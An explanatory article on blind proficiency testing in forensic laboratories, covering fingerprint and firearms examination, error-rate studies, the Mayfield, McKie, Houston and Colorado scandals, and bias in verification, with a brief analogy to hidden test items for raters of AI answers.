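# Blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories, and whether hidden test items can audit raters of AI answers

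## What forensic examiners decide and how they are tested

Forensic laboratories examine physical evidence, such as fingerprints, bullets, blood samples and drugs, and report their findings to police and courts. Blind proficiency testing measures how often those findings are right. Laboratory staff create a mock case with a known true answer, called the *ground truth*, and add it to an examiner's ordinary work without telling the examiner that it is a test. The mock case is also called a blind test case, blind proficiency test or blind quality control case. AI developers do something similar when they mix items with known answers into the queue of a person who rates AI answers.

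Blind proficiency testing matters most when a forensic result is one person's opinion. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, contrast instrument readings, such as the chemistry of a paint scraping, with visual comparisons of patterns, such as fingerprints or the marks on a bullet. Anyone can inspect the measurement behind a paint result and estimate its accuracy, but a pattern comparison yields only the examiner's verdict. Brooks (2023), in *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020*, counted about 180,000 requests to US laboratories for fingerprint work and 225,000 for firearms and toolmark work in a single year.

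### From fingerprint to report

A *latent print* is a mark that a finger or palm leaves by chance on a surface. It is usually partial or smudged, and other marks may lie across it. Laboratory or police staff make it visible with powder or glue fumes and often lift it with tape onto a card. The examiner then compares it with an *exemplar*, a cleaner print taken deliberately from a known person with ink or a scanner.

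Most examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). In the analysis, the examiner decides whether the latent print holds enough detail to be worth comparing. If it does not, the examiner records it as having no value and stops. This sorting is a large part of the job. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, an independent laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, 17 examiners reported on 20,494 latent prints in 2018, or about 1,200 each. According to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, they first checked whether each print was good enough for a database search.

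Investigators who already have a suspect can supply that person's exemplars. Otherwise the examiner searches the latent print in an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), a database of prints from known people. The system returns a list of the most similar prints on file, and the examiner decides whether any of them comes from the same finger as the latent print. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) warns that this step may raise the risk of a mistake, because the software picks candidates for their likeness to the latent print, so they are far more similar to it than a suspect's prints would be by chance. The FBI's system held the prints of more than 58 million people at the time of that study, and a search of that many people can turn up a stranger's print that closely resembles a smudged mark.

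In the comparison, the examiner goes back and forth between the two prints, looking for ridge endings, forks and other details that appear in the same order and relative position. Two prints of one finger never look exactly alike, because skin stretches and pressure distorts the mark, so the examiner also has to weigh the differences. In the evaluation, the examiner reaches a conclusion.

Verification means a second examiner goes over the case. Professional guidelines cited in the 2011 study require it when the first examiner has reported a match and make it optional otherwise. In a process map from NIST, the US standards institute, each agency's policy determines when a conclusion needs verifying and what happens if the two examiners disagree. The result then goes to whoever asked for it. Local practice varies in ways that matter for testing. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain in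 *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that Houston reports a database hit as a "preliminary AFIS association" and does a full confirming examination if someone requests one.

### From bullet or cartridge case to report

When a gun fires, its barrel scores the bullet, and the firing pin and other parts stamp the cartridge case, the metal shell that held the powder. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe how Houston's examiners use these marks. If police have recovered a gun, the examiner fires it to obtain *test fires*, bullets and cartridge cases known to come from that gun. The examiner then views a test fire and a piece of evidence side by side under a comparison microscope. Without a gun, the examiner can still examine whether the same weapon fired two bullets from a scene.

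The marks differ in how much they narrow down which gun could have made them. *Class characteristics* come from the maker's design, such as the number and twist of the grooves in the barrel or the shape of the firing pin, and every gun of that design shares them. *Individual characteristics* arise by accident, for instance because the edge of a cutting tool changes as it works, and examiners treat them as unique to one gun. *Subclass characteristics* fall in between. They are shared by the parts that one tool made while it was in roughly the same state of wear, and an examiner can mistake them for individual characteristics.

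If the class characteristics disagree, the examiner can rule the gun out. If they agree, the conclusion depends on the finer marks. Houston's police normally enter cartridge cases into a firearms database, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN), before they send the evidence for examination. At the Houston lab, a second examiner verifies every comparison, and a third reviews the file before the report goes out.

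### Three conclusions, all of them opinions

The US Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) gives the department's examiners three conclusions to choose from.

- *Identification*: the two prints came from the same source. The examiner has found so much matching detail that they would not expect to see the same arrangement in a print from anyone else.
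- *Elimination*, which fingerprint examiners call *exclusion*: the two prints came from different sources.
- *Inconclusive*: there is too little clear detail to say either.

The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) has the same three conclusions for bullets and cartridge cases. It lets an examiner answer "inconclusive" after seeing some similarity but not enough to decide, no similarity at all, or some dissimilarity but not enough to decide, so one word covers cases that lean in opposite directions. Some fingerprint experts want to separate these cases. A 2023 ballot draft of the *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions*, from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board, has a five-step scale, with "inconclusive with similarities" and "inconclusive with dissimilarities" on either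 side of the plain "inconclusive".

No scale of this kind has a numerical threshold at which similarity becomes a match. The Justice Department says a conclusion is "ultimately an examiner's decision" and is not based on a statistical measurement. Its examiners may not claim a zero error rate or absolute certainty, or cite the number of comparisons they have done in their career as proof of accuracy. The academy's 2023 draft defines a conclusion as a "personal judgement" and requires examiners to state it as opinion. The published version, the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2025), sets the categories but does not cover how examiners judge the strength of the evidence.

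Elimination on class characteristics is the decision closest to a plain measurement, because a bullet with six grooves did not come out of a barrel with five. The examiner still has to judge whether a battered bullet's grooves are clear enough to count. Similarly, under the 2023 draft for fingerprints, an examiner may exclude a person who has no whorls if the latent print is a clear whorl, but only when confident that nothing has distorted the mark.

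In the 2011 fingerprint study, examiners often disagreed about the same pair of prints. The 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs from a pool of 744, so an average of 23 people judged each pair. On prints that they rated good enough to support an identification, examiners were unanimous for only 48% of same-finger pairs and 33% of different-finger pairs. In 23% of all decisions on same-finger pairs, the examiner did not make an identification that at least one other examiner had correctly made. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, so examiners may agree more in routine work, though most participants who answered a survey thought the material representative of casework.

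### Two error rates

Testers make the items themselves so that they know which conclusions are wrong. A *same-source pair* comes from one finger or one gun, and a *different-source pair* comes from two. An examiner makes an error by reporting an identification for a different-source pair or an elimination for a same-source pair. An inconclusive answer is harder to score, because the tester can know who left a print without knowing whether it was clear enough for an examiner to tell.

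Suppose that examiners judge 300 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source pairs | 140 | 6 | 54 | 200 |
| Different-source pairs | 1 | 59 | 40 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly report as identifications. In the table, it is 1 in 100, or 1%. The *false negative rate* is the share of same-source pairs that examiners wrongly report as eliminations. In the table, it is 6 in 200, or 3%. Both totals include inconclusive answers, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

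The chance that a particular identification is wrong depends on both rates and on the share of pairs reaching the examiner that come from the same source. In the table, only 1 identification in 141 is false. But most candidates from database searches are not the source of the print. If the same examiners compared 20 same-source pairs and 1,000 different-source pairs from such searches, with the same habits, they would make 14 correct identifications and 10 false ones. Verification might catch some of the false ones, but an error rate of 1% on different-source pairs is less reassuring when nearly every pair is a non-match.

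### Four ways of checking an examiner

Laboratories and researchers have four main ways of checking this work, and only some of them can produce an error rate.

| Check | Who knows it is a test | Do the testers know the true answer? | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced test (also open or declared test) | The examiner and the laboratory | Yes | The examiner's analysis and comparison of prepared items |
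| Blind test case | The staff who made it, and any outsiders who helped; not the examiner | Yes | The route from the arrival of evidence to the report, including verification |
| Blind verification | Nobody: it is usually a real case | No | One examination, which a second examiner repeats without seeing the first conclusion |
| Black-box study | The volunteer examiners | Yes | The examiners' decisions alone, without the laboratory around them |

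Announced tests usually come from a commercial vendor. They suit comparisons between laboratories, since many laboratories can receive the same items. Hundl and colleagues point out that the packaging, paperwork and case numbers do not look like those of real evidence, and that the test may bypass the help and second opinions an examiner gets in casework. Blind test cases cover these parts of casework too, provided that the people who make them are kept separate from the people who examine them. In Houston, a quality division separate from the laboratory sections makes the test cases and has run the blind programme since 2015.

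In an ordinary verification at Houston, the second examiner can read the first examiner's notes and conclusion. In a blind verification, managers hide them so that the second examiner has to start afresh. This reduces the risk that the second examiner defers to the first, but unlike a blind test, it has no known answer, so it cannot reveal a mistake that both examiners make. According to the 2011 study, if only identifications go to a second examiner, that examiner can guess the first conclusion, so the laboratory has to mix in cases with other outcomes.

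The 2011 study is a *black-box study*, in which researchers give examiners pairs whose correct answers the researchers know and record the conclusions, without asking how the examiners reached them. Participants knew they were in a study, worked on images in special software, and nobody verified their decisions. The researchers wrote that participants would ideally not have known, but doubted that hidden tests were feasible for agencies that mostly handle physical evidence, where every item needs a documented chain of custody.

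Burch, Durose and colleagues report in *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* that a laboratory must run proficiency tests to gain and keep accreditation, the formal approval an outside body gives after assessing its procedures. The tests need not be hidden, and most are not. In the 2020 survey that Brooks reports, 90% of US public crime laboratories held accreditation and 98% used announced tests, but only 11% used blind ones. About a third also had a second examiner redo randomly chosen cases, but this, like verification, provides no known answer to check against. The surveys count a laboratory as using blind tests whatever kind of evidence those tests involve, so the share that tests fingerprint or firearms examiners this way may be smaller than 11%.

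Blind testing was once more common. Burch and colleagues report that 27% of laboratories used it in 2002 and 10% in both 2009 and 2014. The 2020 figure shows no sign of a recovery, though it is not strictly comparable because that survey counted laboratories under one management as a single unit. In 2014, 39% of federal laboratories ran blind tests, compared with 8% of county, 7% of state and 5% of municipal laboratories.

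## The misidentifications and laboratory scandals that led to calls for hidden tests

Blind tests were becoming rarer in American laboratories when several wrong results became public scandals. The collapse of the Houston police laboratory's DNA section in 2002 and the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match in 2004 helped bring about a national review of forensic science. A disputed fingerprint helped bring about a similar review in Scotland. A fourth scandal, in Colorado, surfaced in 2023, long after the American review, and ended with a prison sentence in September 2026. In all four cases, police and prosecutors relied on work that had passed the laboratory's own checks.

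### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people and injuring more than 1,400. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. Eight days after the bombings, the FBI Laboratory wrongly identified one of the prints as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. After about 70 interviews, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), which reconstructs how the error happened.

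The FBI had searched the print against a file of millions, and the software returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the latent print and identified Mayfield. A second examiner verified the identification, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed. The FBI then put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing linking him to the Madrid attacks.

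On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared Mayfield's prints with the mark and got a negative result. Two days later, without asking why, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident" in the identification. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to explain it, and on 6 May agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone a court may detain to secure their testimony. On 19 May a fingerprint expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI, and the Spanish police reported the same day that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. The government later apologised and paid him a reported $2 million.

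The error began when ten points in the latent print, places where a ridge ends or splits, happened to match points in the prints of both Mayfield and Daoud. They matched in position, ridge direction and the number of ridges between them. Database searches tend to produce such near-matches, and this search could not have found Daoud because his prints were not in the FBI's file.

The examiners also explained away differences between the latent print and Mayfield's. The whole upper left part of the latent print did not correspond to Mayfield's finger. They attributed this to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap and the pressure looked the same on both sides. In murky parts of the latent print, they began to see details they had already seen in Mayfield's clear one. The Office of the Inspector General considers this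 "circular reasoning" a significant cause of the error. The examiners relied on tiny features such as pores too, and none of these turned out to match Daoud's finger.

Some countries require a minimum number of matching points, but that rule would not necessarily have protected Mayfield, because the examiners believed they had at least 15 and Spain's threshold was 12.

A blind test case would probably not have caught this error. The testers would have needed a latent print whose true source was missing from the database while a very similar print from someone else was in it, and the Inspector General's investigators found no systematic study of how often such similar prints occur. Hundl and colleagues describe how testers at the Houston Forensic Science Center use prints from staff volunteers whose record prints are in the local database under false names, so the database contains the true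 source. Testers could instead run prints from people who are not on file through the database and build cases around the most similar results. Such cases might reveal whether examiners reinterpret a latent print once they have seen a candidate. They would not have tested how the FBI responded when a foreign laboratory disagreed, which was the other failure.

### Shirley McKie and the mark on the door frame

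In January 1997, someone murdered Marion Ross at her home in Kilmarnock, Scotland. The fingerprint bureau of the Scottish Criminal Record Office attributed a mark on the bathroom door frame, labelled Y7, to Shirley McKie, a detective on the case. McKie said she had never gone beyond the porch. The bureau also attributed a print on a tin from the home of a suspect, David Asbury, to Ross, and a jury convicted Asbury of the murder.

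McKie repeated her denial under oath at Asbury's trial, and prosecutors charged her with perjury. Four of the bureau's examiners had signed the identification of Y7, and an outside expert her lawyers consulted agreed with them. Two American examiners disagreed and testified for her, and the jury acquitted her in 1999. An appeal court quashed Asbury's conviction in 2002, after he had spent about three years in prison. The Scottish government paid McKie £750,000 in 2006.

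The bureau's examiners kept defending the identification, and only a public inquiry under a judge, Sir Anthony Campbell, officially settled the matter. His report, published in December 2011, almost 15 years after the murder, concluded that the examiners had misidentified both marks. He blamed human error for both mistakes and found no conspiracy or impropriety, since the examiners sincerely held their opinions. He also wrote that fingerprint examiners were poorly equipped to explain their conclusions, because they were used to treating those conclusions as certain and other people seldom challenged them. He did not find fingerprint comparison inherently unreliable, but he made 86 recommendations.

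A blind test case could not have settled who left the mark Y7, because nobody knew who had touched the door frame. It is better to send a disputed mark to examiners elsewhere, under another case name, without telling them what anyone has concluded.

Hidden tests might have changed how the bureau reacted, however. When an examiner gets a mock case wrong, the laboratory cannot dispute the answer, because its own staff made the print, and no prosecution depends on the result. A bureau with a record of such mistakes would have found it harder to treat a challenge to Y7 as unthinkable, and its examiners would have had some experience of being shown their errors.

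### The Houston police laboratory

The Houston scandal involved routine failures in DNA and drug analysis. In November 2002, a local television station, KHOU, asked outside experts to look at DNA work by the Houston Police Department's crime laboratory, and they found serious mistakes. State auditors inspected the laboratory the next month, and the department stopped its DNA testing. The laboratory was not accredited at the time.

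In one of the cases, a jury convicted Josiah Sutton of rape in 1999 after the laboratory reported that his DNA matched the evidence. New tests in 2003 excluded him, and he left prison after about four and a half years.

The city hired Michael Bromwich, a former Inspector General of the Justice Department, to investigate. His team reviewed thousands of old cases and published its final report in 2007. The team found major problems in about a third of the DNA cases it reviewed. Analysts had left out results that might have helped defendants and had overstated the statistical weight of matches. Two drug analysts had reported results of tests they never ran, which forensic scientists call *drylabbing*. Bromwich's team blamed bad training, weak supervision and years of neglect by the police department and the city. The investigation alone cost more than $5 million.

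The department reopened the DNA section, then suspended testing again in January 2008 after an internal inquiry concluded that the head of the section had helped analysts cheat on a proficiency test. She resigned. The test was announced, so everyone involved knew which samples were part of it.

Hidden tests are well suited to catching failures like these. An analyst who skips a test has to guess the result, and a tester can make that guess wrong by submitting a harmless powder that looks like cocaine. The Houston Forensic Science Center now uses non-controlled substances in some of its mock drug cases. Nobody can coach an analyst through a test if neither of them knows it is a test. A DNA section that made major mistakes in a third of its cases would have made them in mock cases too.

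The mock cases have to contain the kind of sample that analysts get wrong. The evidence against Sutton included DNA from more than one person, and such mixtures are hard to interpret. The mock DNA cases that Hundl and colleagues describe each contain DNA from a single known person, so an analyst could pass them all and still misread a mixture.

### Yvonne Woods and the Colorado Bureau of Investigation

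Yvonne Woods analysed DNA for almost 30 years at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, which runs the state's crime laboratory. In September 2026 a court sentenced her to ten years in prison for tampering that had upended convictions and forced courts to reduce sentences (Miller, 2026, *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA*).

A colleague had raised concerns about her work in 2018. The bureau took her off DNA cases for a time and then let her return. In September 2023, staff using old cases for a research project noticed that data were missing from one of hers. The bureau then reviewed her career and eventually listed more than 1,000 affected cases. In 2024 the legislature set aside about $7.5 million, mainly for new tests and for prosecutors' reviews of old convictions.

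According to the bureau's review, Woods deleted and altered data to hide her tampering with controls, the samples that show whether a test has worked. She also deleted data showing that she had skipped steps when something went wrong. The review did not find that she had invented DNA profiles or falsified matches. Other scientists had checked her case files, but they saw only the data she had left in them.

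This makes Woods's misconduct harder to catch with hidden tests than the word "falsified" suggests. If a tester sends in a clean, plentiful sample and checks only the reported answer, an analyst who cuts corners may well pass, because the shortcut does no harm on such a sample. To expose the habit, the tester needs samples on which the shortcut leads to a wrong report, such as a swab with a known trace of male DNA that shows up only if the analyst repeats the test. The quality division could also compare the machine's original data with the case file. It can do this with real cases too, but in a mock case it knows what the data should contain.

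### How often an error has to happen before a hidden test finds it

These cases differ mainly in how often the errors occur. Suppose a laboratory submits 120 mock cases a year, about the rate Houston planned for latent print comparisons in 2018, and its examiners make a Mayfield-type error once in 10,000 comparisons, an invented figure. The chance that such an error occurs in at least one of the year's mock cases is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰, or about 1%. If a careless analyst gets one case in ten wrong, the chance of at least one error in 24 mock cases is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%.

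Both figures apply only if the mock cases are as hard as real ones. Easier cases lower the chance in both examples, and deliberately hard ones raise it. A laboratory worried about near-doubles would therefore do better to design mock cases around them than to add more ordinary ones.

A hidden testing programme also samples the work of everyone in the laboratory, including people nobody suspects. In Houston a television station exposed the bad work, and in Colorado a research project did so by accident. The Colorado bureau had a specific warning about one analyst in 2018 but took another five years to find out how far the problem went.

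### Why a second examiner did not catch the errors

Verification exists to stop a wrong conclusion before it leaves the laboratory. In the two fingerprint cases, several people re-examined the prints and agreed with the first examiner's mistake. They all knew, or could easily guess, what that examiner had concluded.

Knowing the first examiner's conclusion can affect the second examination. The verifier knows what to look for, and can usually find something that fits in a smudged print. Disagreeing also means challenging a colleague, who may be senior. Several members of the panel of fingerprint experts that the FBI convened in June 2004 criticised the Mayfield examination, and some of them called the verification "tainted" by knowledge of the first conclusion. The Office of the Inspector General was more cautious. It discussed the independence of verification as a factor that might have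 contributed to the error, but could not say definitively that it had. The court's expert also knew the FBI's conclusion, because the court had asked him to review its identification.

Firearms examiners have made similar errors more recently. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes an announced test in 2023 in which many examiners wrongly matched bullets from different guns. One of them had asked a qualified colleague to verify the conclusion, and the colleague, who already knew what it was, agreed without further discussion. In a real case in Rhode Island in 2024, three examiners reported a match between items whose class characteristics differed, which should have ruled out a match.

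Scurich and Albright conclude that non-blind verification reinforces errors instead of catching them, and that laboratories should abandon it. They consider it worse than useless because courts mistake the second examiner's agreement for independent support. They know of only one empirical study of verification in firearms work, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues, 2020), which followed examiners in Europe through their real cases.

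In that study, the two examiners disagreed on 42.3% of conclusions when the second did not know the first's view and on 12.5% when the second did, so blind verifiers disagreed a little more than three times as often. Scurich and Albright report this as odds of disagreement five times higher under blind verification. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, which gives 0.73 (42.3/57.7) for blind verifiers and 0.14 (12.5/87.5) for the others, a ratio of about five.

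The examiners were judging how strongly the marks supported a conclusion, so a disagreement did not necessarily mean that one reported a match and the other ruled it out. The higher-status examiner's proposed conclusion had about 2.5 times higher odds of becoming the final one than the lower-status examiner's. Scurich and Albright add that the gap between blind and non-blind verification was wider when the first examiner had the higher status, for example because they were allowed to testify in court.

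This is good evidence that verifiers defer to what they know, but not that blind verification makes reports more accurate. The examiners were working on real cases, so nobody knew who was right when they disagreed. In some of the extra disagreements, the verifier may have been wrong and the first examiner right.

Studies with known answers come closer to measuring accuracy. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* retested examiners some months after a first round of comparisons, and estimated that an independent second examiner would contradict 81% of false eliminations. This is partly because a few examiners make a disproportionate share of these errors, so a colleague picked at random is likely to do better. But a laboratory benefits only if it verifies eliminations, which the professional guidelines left optional. For the 2011 fingerprint study,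 researchers had searched the FBI's database for prints that were easy to confuse. Independent examination would have caught every false identification in that study, though there were only six.

Managers in Houston's firearms section have picked about one case a month for blind verification since November 2015. The section had completed 40 of these verifications by the end of 2018. Hundl and colleagues report that in eight of them the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to consult, explaining their reasons to each other until they agreed. If they had not agreed, a third examiner would have done an independent analysis, but that never happened.

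With only forty cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to one in three. The verifiers also knew the verification was blind, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even so, examiners in an accredited laboratory initially disagreed in a fifth of the cases, and an ordinary verification might have hidden some of those disagreements. The consultations can reintroduce deference, because the examiners then know each other's views, and the European study suggests that the senior examiner will prevail more often.

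Blind verification, unlike a mock case, checks the actual print that could send someone to jail, but the correct answer is not known. Houston runs some of its blind verifications on mock cases, which have known answers. A laboratory that did this often enough could measure how many errors its verifiers catch.

### What the national reports asked for

At Congress's request, a National Academy of Sciences committee examined forensic science and published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009. The committee cited the Mayfield error and the Houston police laboratory. Its main criticism was that hardly any method except DNA analysis had solid evidence that it could link a mark to one particular person or object. The report also questioned whether firearms examiners could do what they claimed and how often they were wrong, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*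 (2026).

The committee made 13 recommendations. It wanted research into how accurate forensic methods are and how examiners' expectations affect them, and it wanted every laboratory to be accredited. It proposed removing public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors, as Houston later did. It also asked laboratories to carry out routine quality control that could identify mistakes, fraud and bias.

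None of the 13 recommendations in the 2009 report explicitly calls for hidden tests. The committee supported them in its discussion of proficiency testing, where it noted that the main US accrediting body recommended blind tests as a more precise measure of a worker's accuracy but did not require them. Hundl and colleagues nevertheless cite the report as the basis for the programme that the new Houston laboratory started in 2015. The committee also wanted checks that detect fraud and bias, which are hard to achieve with announced tests alone, as the cheating in Houston had shown the year before the report.

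In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised Barack Obama, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council said that a method must work in general and that the particular examiner must be able to apply it, two requirements that courts had tended to treat as one. Only black-box studies can establish that a subjective comparison method works, and the council thought that only proficiency tests could show that an examiner can apply it.

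The council also wanted fingerprint examiners to disclose whether they had written down the features of the latent print before looking at the suspect's print, and whether they had known other facts about the case. The first disclosure addresses the circular reasoning in the Mayfield examination, because anyone can compare the earlier record with the final one and see which features the examiner added only after the comparison.

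The council said that laboratories should pursue tests that examiners do not recognise as tests, and it expected them to be in wide use within five years, at least in large laboratories. It thought requiring them was not yet realistic because nobody had designed and evaluated the procedures. Four years later, the 2020 survey of US public laboratories showed no sign that they were coming into wide use.

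## What announced tests and volunteer studies say about error rates

Fingerprint and firearms examiners have taken part in many black-box studies and proficiency tests, both of which the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had called for. In most of the black-box studies, examiners wrongly reported a match for fewer than 1% of different-source pairs. In a 2023 commercial proficiency test of bullets, examiners wrongly reported a match for 19% of such pairs. All these examiners knew they were being tested, and those in the black-box studies had volunteered.

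Much of the evidence comes from three studies. The FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, ran the 2011 fingerprint study. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues ran a second fingerprint study in 2022 and published it in 2025. It had 156 examiners and used prints returned by searches of the FBI's database. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes its design. The third study tested 173 firearms examiners on bullets and cartridge cases, and *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports the results. Researchers call it the FBI/Ames study because the FBI ran it with the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory.

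| Study | False positive rate | False negative rate | Inconclusive, same source | Inconclusive, different source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 31% | 11% |
| Fingerprints from database searches, 2025 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Bullets, FBI/Ames | 0.7% | 2.9% | 20% | 65% |
| Cartridge cases, FBI/Ames | 0.9% | 1.8% | 24% | 51% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2011 row covers only latent prints that the examiner rated good enough to support an identification. The 2025 row covers every answer, including the roughly one in six where the examiner said the print had no value. The firearms rows leave out the few items that examiners called unsuitable.

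### Fingerprints

In the 2011 study, examiners made six wrong identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, and five people made all six. Examiners also made 450 wrong exclusions in 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger, and most of them made at least one. The rate of wrong exclusions was about fifty times the rate of wrong identifications.

Hicklin and colleagues tested the 2011 researchers' concern that the look-alike prints returned by database searches would lead to more mistakes. Each examiner received 20 same-finger and 80 different-finger pairs from a pool of 300. The false positive rate stayed close to the 2011 figure, so the growth of the database does not seem to have made examiners much less accurate, though the two studies used different people and prints. The share of identifications that are wrong also depends on the mix of pairs. With this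 study's mix, these rates imply that about 1 identification in 80 is wrong.

Examiners made many more false identifications in another fingerprint study, which Pacheco and colleagues ran at the Miami-Dade Police Department in Florida and reported in 2014. NIJ's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* (2015), a summary from the Justice Department's research arm, calls the examiners "remarkably accurate" even without a second opinion. It reports a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 3% after independent reviewers had checked the decisions.

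The President's Council looked at the decisions before review. It counted 42 false identifications among 995 definite answers on different-source pairs, or about 1 in 24. The researchers thought that 35 of the 42 might be clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong finger. Without those, the rate falls to 7 in 960, or about 1 in 137. The council objected to discarding errors afterward, and it was right to object in the case of casework, since a clerical error can also put the wrong name in a report. A laboratory may well catch most of these errors in verification, but then the 0% is the combined error rate of the examiner and the reviewer.

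### Bullets and cartridge cases

Many older firearms studies recorded no errors, partly because of their design. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) lists 17 earlier studies, nine of which used a *closed set*, in which every questioned bullet or cartridge case has its match among the reference samples. An examiner can succeed on a closed set by picking the closest candidate, without deciding whether it is close enough. Six of the nine studies recorded no errors, and the highest error rate among the other three was 0.4%. In an *open set*, some items have no match. A 2014 open-set study of cartridge cases had a false positive rate of 0.94%, but a later one with bullets from 35 guns had a rate of 0.08%, so the design of the set is not the only influence on error rates.

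The FBI/Ames study used an open set, with true matches in about a third of the comparisons. Each packet held 15 sets of bullets and 15 of cartridge cases, and each set had one questioned item and two reference items from a single gun. The researchers tried to make the comparisons hard. The questioned and reference items in a set always came from the same make and model of gun, so examiners could not use class characteristics to rule out a match. Many of the barrels and slides were made consecutively, which makes shared subclass marks more likely. The ammunition had steel cases and steel-jacketed bullets, which take marks less readily than softer metals. The researchers also asked examiners not to consult colleagues or use their laboratory's checks.

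Under these conditions, examiners wrongly matched 20 of 2,842 different-source bullet sets and 26 of 2,835 different-source cartridge case sets. Allowing for differences between examiners, the 95% confidence interval for the average false positive rate on bullets was 0.31% to 1.42%.

Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and the worst of them wrongly matched 4 of 18 sets. About 80% made no error of either kind on bullets, but making no errors on so few items is weak evidence that an individual examiner is accurate. An examiner who wrongly matches 1 different-source pair in 20 would still judge 20 such pairs without a mistake about 36% of the time.

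When bullets came from two different guns, the firearms examiners ruled out a common source in only 34% of comparisons and called 65% inconclusive. Fingerprint examiners in the 2011 study, by contrast, excluded nearly nine in ten pairs of prints from different fingers. Some laboratories forbid elimination when the class characteristics agree, but that rule applied to only 7% of the firearms examiners. A person whose gun did not fire the bullet would therefore seldom be wrongly tied to it, but the examination would often not help clear them.

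Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found the same imbalance in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, which tested 228 examiners from US crime laboratories. When the researchers counted only definite answers, examiners were right more than 99% of the time on both same-source and different-source pairs. When they also counted inconclusive answers, examiners had identified 93.4% of same-source pairs but eliminated only 63.5% of different-source pairs. Guyll and colleagues conclude that the technique is valid, and add that an inconclusive answer is itself mild evidence that two guns were involved. How to score inconclusive answers is disputed.

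### Damaged bullets and mixed ammunition

The 2024 study by NIST and Noblis used material closer to what police recover. In it, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons of 1,240 sets of bullets. Some bullets were damaged, and some sets had two evidence bullets and no test fires, as happens when police have not found a gun.

NIST and Noblis then asked the Bullet Black Box Working Group, firearms experts who included some of the study's authors, to consider what the results meant for casework. The group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) gives no overall error rate, and the members strongly caution against quoting one from the study. Results varied with the gun, the ammunition and the damage to the bullet, so any average depends on the mix the researchers included. For example, bullets from Glock 17 pistols, which have rounded *polygonal* rifling, led to far more inconclusive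 answers than bullets from guns with conventional grooves.

Every false identification involved bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of grooves. Almost all the false eliminations involved two evidence bullets from the same gun, one with a full metal jacket and one with a hollow point. A laboratory could write mock cases around both situations, and the working group wants training and proficiency tests to include these situations.

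Here too, a few participants made a large share of the errors. Two made more than half of the false identifications, and three made nearly half of the false eliminations. The working group notes the same pattern in other fields, including Hicklin and colleagues' fingerprint study, in which one participant made more than half of the false identifications. Volunteer studies can show that such examiners exist, but because the answers are anonymous, a laboratory cannot find out whether it employs one.

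Most participants who made no errors also gave fewer correct definite answers than average, because they called more comparisons inconclusive. Since examiners can avoid errors by rarely giving a definite answer, the working group wants laboratories to look at correct and inconclusive answers as well as errors.

No second examiner repeated any of the false identifications. The working group takes this as a sign that blind verification would usually catch them. But an average of only 2.3 people saw each set, so a mistake had few chances to recur. Only 12% of participants said their agency always required blind verification. The group recommends that a second examiner check every conclusion, including inconclusive ones, and that at least some of these checks be blind. It also recommends that laboratories assign verifiers instead of letting examiners choose their own.

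### Volunteers and unanswered items

Khan and Carriquiry (2023) argue in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that black-box studies cannot supply an error rate for a whole profession, because participants volunteer and often leave items unanswered. As far as they knew, every such study up to then had relied on volunteers.

To see who might be missing, they collected the CVs of 60 firearms experts from a database of court materials and checked them against the entry rules in the FBI/Ames team's published plan. Those rules included working for a public laboratory and belonging to the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the main professional body. Only 38% of the experts met both conditions.

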